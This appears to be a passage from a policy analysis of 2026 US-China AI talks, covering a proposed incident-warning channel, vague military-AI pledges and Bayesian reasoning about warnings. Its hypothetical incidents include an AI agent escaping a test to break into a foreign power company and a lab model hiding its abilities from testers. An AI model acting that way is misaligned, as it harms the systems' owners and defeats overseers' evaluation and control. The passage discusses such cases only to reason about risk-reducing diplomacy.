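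| Next step | An action plan for the whole relationship | A fourth meeting in December |

Xinhua's Chinese-language readout uses the usual Chinese word for AI when summarising Xi, but a literal translation of the new term, "super intelligence", when summarising Trump, who wanted to cooperate on it along with farm products and energy. The English version omits Trump's remark. The White House had announced two months earlier that both sides would use the term, but Beijing was still treating it as Trump's.

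The "minimum guardrails" are even less clear. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a machine-written summary, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were good to have but hadn't discussed what they would be. The summary also reports that Trump said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation.

The most specific claim came from Bessent the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

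1. People should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
2. AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
3. No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These promises differ. If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets, the attack satisfies the third promise but breaks the first. It breaks the second only if each strike counts as a major action. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute without reading them is also "involved", but has little control over the strikes.

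China does not appear to have confirmed any of the three versions. Its readouts don't mention military decisions, and Xi's general phrase about human control may or may not cover them. Eight days after Bessent's interview, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the promise would work. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but nobody can hold China to the promise until Beijing repeats it.

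The agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 was firmer. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments reported it at the time. The agreement covered one decision about one kind of weapon, and it required human control rather than just human involvement. It had no means of checking compliance either, and it was easy to make because neither government had said it wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 promise would cover far more of what armed forces do with AI, which may be why it is much vaguer.

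Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a similarly undemanding declaration in Shenzhen. They said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no timetable, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. Putin said that the declaration would not force countries to comply.

The November session of the AI dialogue doesn't seem to have taken place, at least publicly. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date, and China's accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention no session. The two presidents discussed AI there, so their governments could say that they had held an "exchange" in November, but a few minutes in a meeting that also covered tariffs and Taiwan isn't much of a dialogue. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on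 dialogues with U.S* (2026) confirms that the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, for the fourth meeting of a group on crisis communication in general.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to address planned tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, but does not list AI among the topics.

### Why a warning channel needs no shared estimate of catastrophe

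Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. They have no enforcement or verification, and they leave the balance of AI power unchanged. A government can therefore accept them even if it thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is tiny, as long as it thinks the other side might misread an accident.

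Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese electricity company. Without further information, Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. It thinks Washington would send a warning after 80% of accidents and would send a false one to disguise 20% of attacks. A warning therefore lowers Beijing's estimate from 50% to 20%, which could easily decide whether China retaliates. This calculation does not depend on how likely or harmful an AI catastrophe would be, or on the winner's advantage.

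A channel also creates a danger by making silence much more suspicious. On the same figures, if no warning comes, Beijing's estimate rises to 80%, because it now expects to hear about accidents.

A channel's usefulness also depends on how quickly companies notice their own accidents. If Washington could warn China about only 30% of accidents, because companies usually found out too late, a warning would lower the estimate from 50% to just 40%, and silence would raise it to just 53%. China would then learn very little from the channel either way, so the AISI finding that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor matters here as well.

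### What counts as an incident, who reports it and what follows

Disagreement about risk becomes a problem again once the two countries have to decide what to report through the channel. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of accidents that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. Both knew what a detonation was, but AI has no equally clear event, and Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report through the new channel.

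The two governments could easily draw the line in different places. The table gives four hypothetical cases, based on the fears each government has stated publicly.

| Event | Who would want a warning | Why the other side might not send one |
|---|---|---|
| An American AI agent enters a Chinese company's systems | China | It would be admitting to an intrusion and revealing what the model can do |
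| Criminals use an open Chinese model to attack American hospitals | The United States | The developer may not know, and can't recall the model |
| An American chatbot spreads false rumours about Chinese leaders | China | Washington would probably call this free speech |
| A model in a Chinese laboratory hides its abilities from testers | The United States | Nobody outside the laboratory has come to harm |

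People worried about loss of control would most want to hear about the last case, which is also the one a government could most easily keep secret. A government that sees control as an engineering problem might not even consider such a case an incident. The third case reflects the Communist Party's fears about its own position.

It is also unclear who would send the warning. Companies own most of the relevant systems, and the American review of new models is voluntary. An OpenAI model entered the Australian health statistics service in June 2026, but Australia's prime minister did not disclose this until late September. The public of a close ally waited three months to learn about that accident, so a rival can't assume that it will hear about one within hours.

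Bessent and He, who negotiated the channel, mainly handle economic policy. They may be well placed to start talks because they already meet regularly, but a warning about an escaped AI agent would have to reach technical experts and military commanders quickly. EconoTimes found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel.

The governments also haven't said what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that they lack both shared criteria for sending a warning and a common understanding of how to respond. A government that trusts its engineers might report a problem and say they had fixed it. A more worried government might expect the developer to withdraw the model, and take a refusal as proof of recklessness.

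An alert without technical details could also encourage racing by making the rival's project look more dangerous than one's own, so governments would need to share some of those details. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder them.

A government may also choose not to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the equipment worked.

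### Whether the channel replaces restraint

Critics can argue that the channel gives both leaders something to announce while they carry on racing. Trump promised to leave AI as it was on the day he met Xi in Washington, and his administration tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent described the promise about military AI in an interview, where he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. People who hear about a new hotline may assume that their government has the problem under control.

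A channel that made accidents less likely to end in disaster could also make racing less frightening, and so end a pause. Progress in safety research can have the same effect.

However, there was no prospect of a pause in 2026. Trump had opposed new limits before the governments agreed on the channel, and Beijing had rejected Amodei's slowdown. There is no sign that either would have accepted a stronger measure if the channel had not been available. Any measure that lowers the risk is useful when two states are already racing.

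The gain from the talks is probably real but limited. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. That makes the groups worth having when AI agents break into foreign systems by accident. They would help much less with an AI system that nobody can stop, since a warning would arrive only after the system had escaped.

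The channel could also help with suspicion of motives, because a state is less likely to report an embarrassing failure if it isn't serious about cooperating. Suppose the United States is worried enough to pause if it sees at least a 30% chance that China will too, but it currently puts that chance at 25%. Suppose it also thinks a China willing to pause would report a dangerous failure in one of its own labs 60% of the time, and an unwilling one 40% of the time. One such report would raise the American estimate to 33%, enough to make a joint pause possible. A report of a failure that the United States could have discovered on its own would be much weaker evidence.

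The two governments could use the incidents of July 2026 to find out whether they agree about what to report. Officials on each side would write down whether they would have sent a warning, when, to whom, and what they would have expected the other side to do. Comparing the answers would show where the governments disagree before either has to send a real warning, and it would reveal no secrets about current models.
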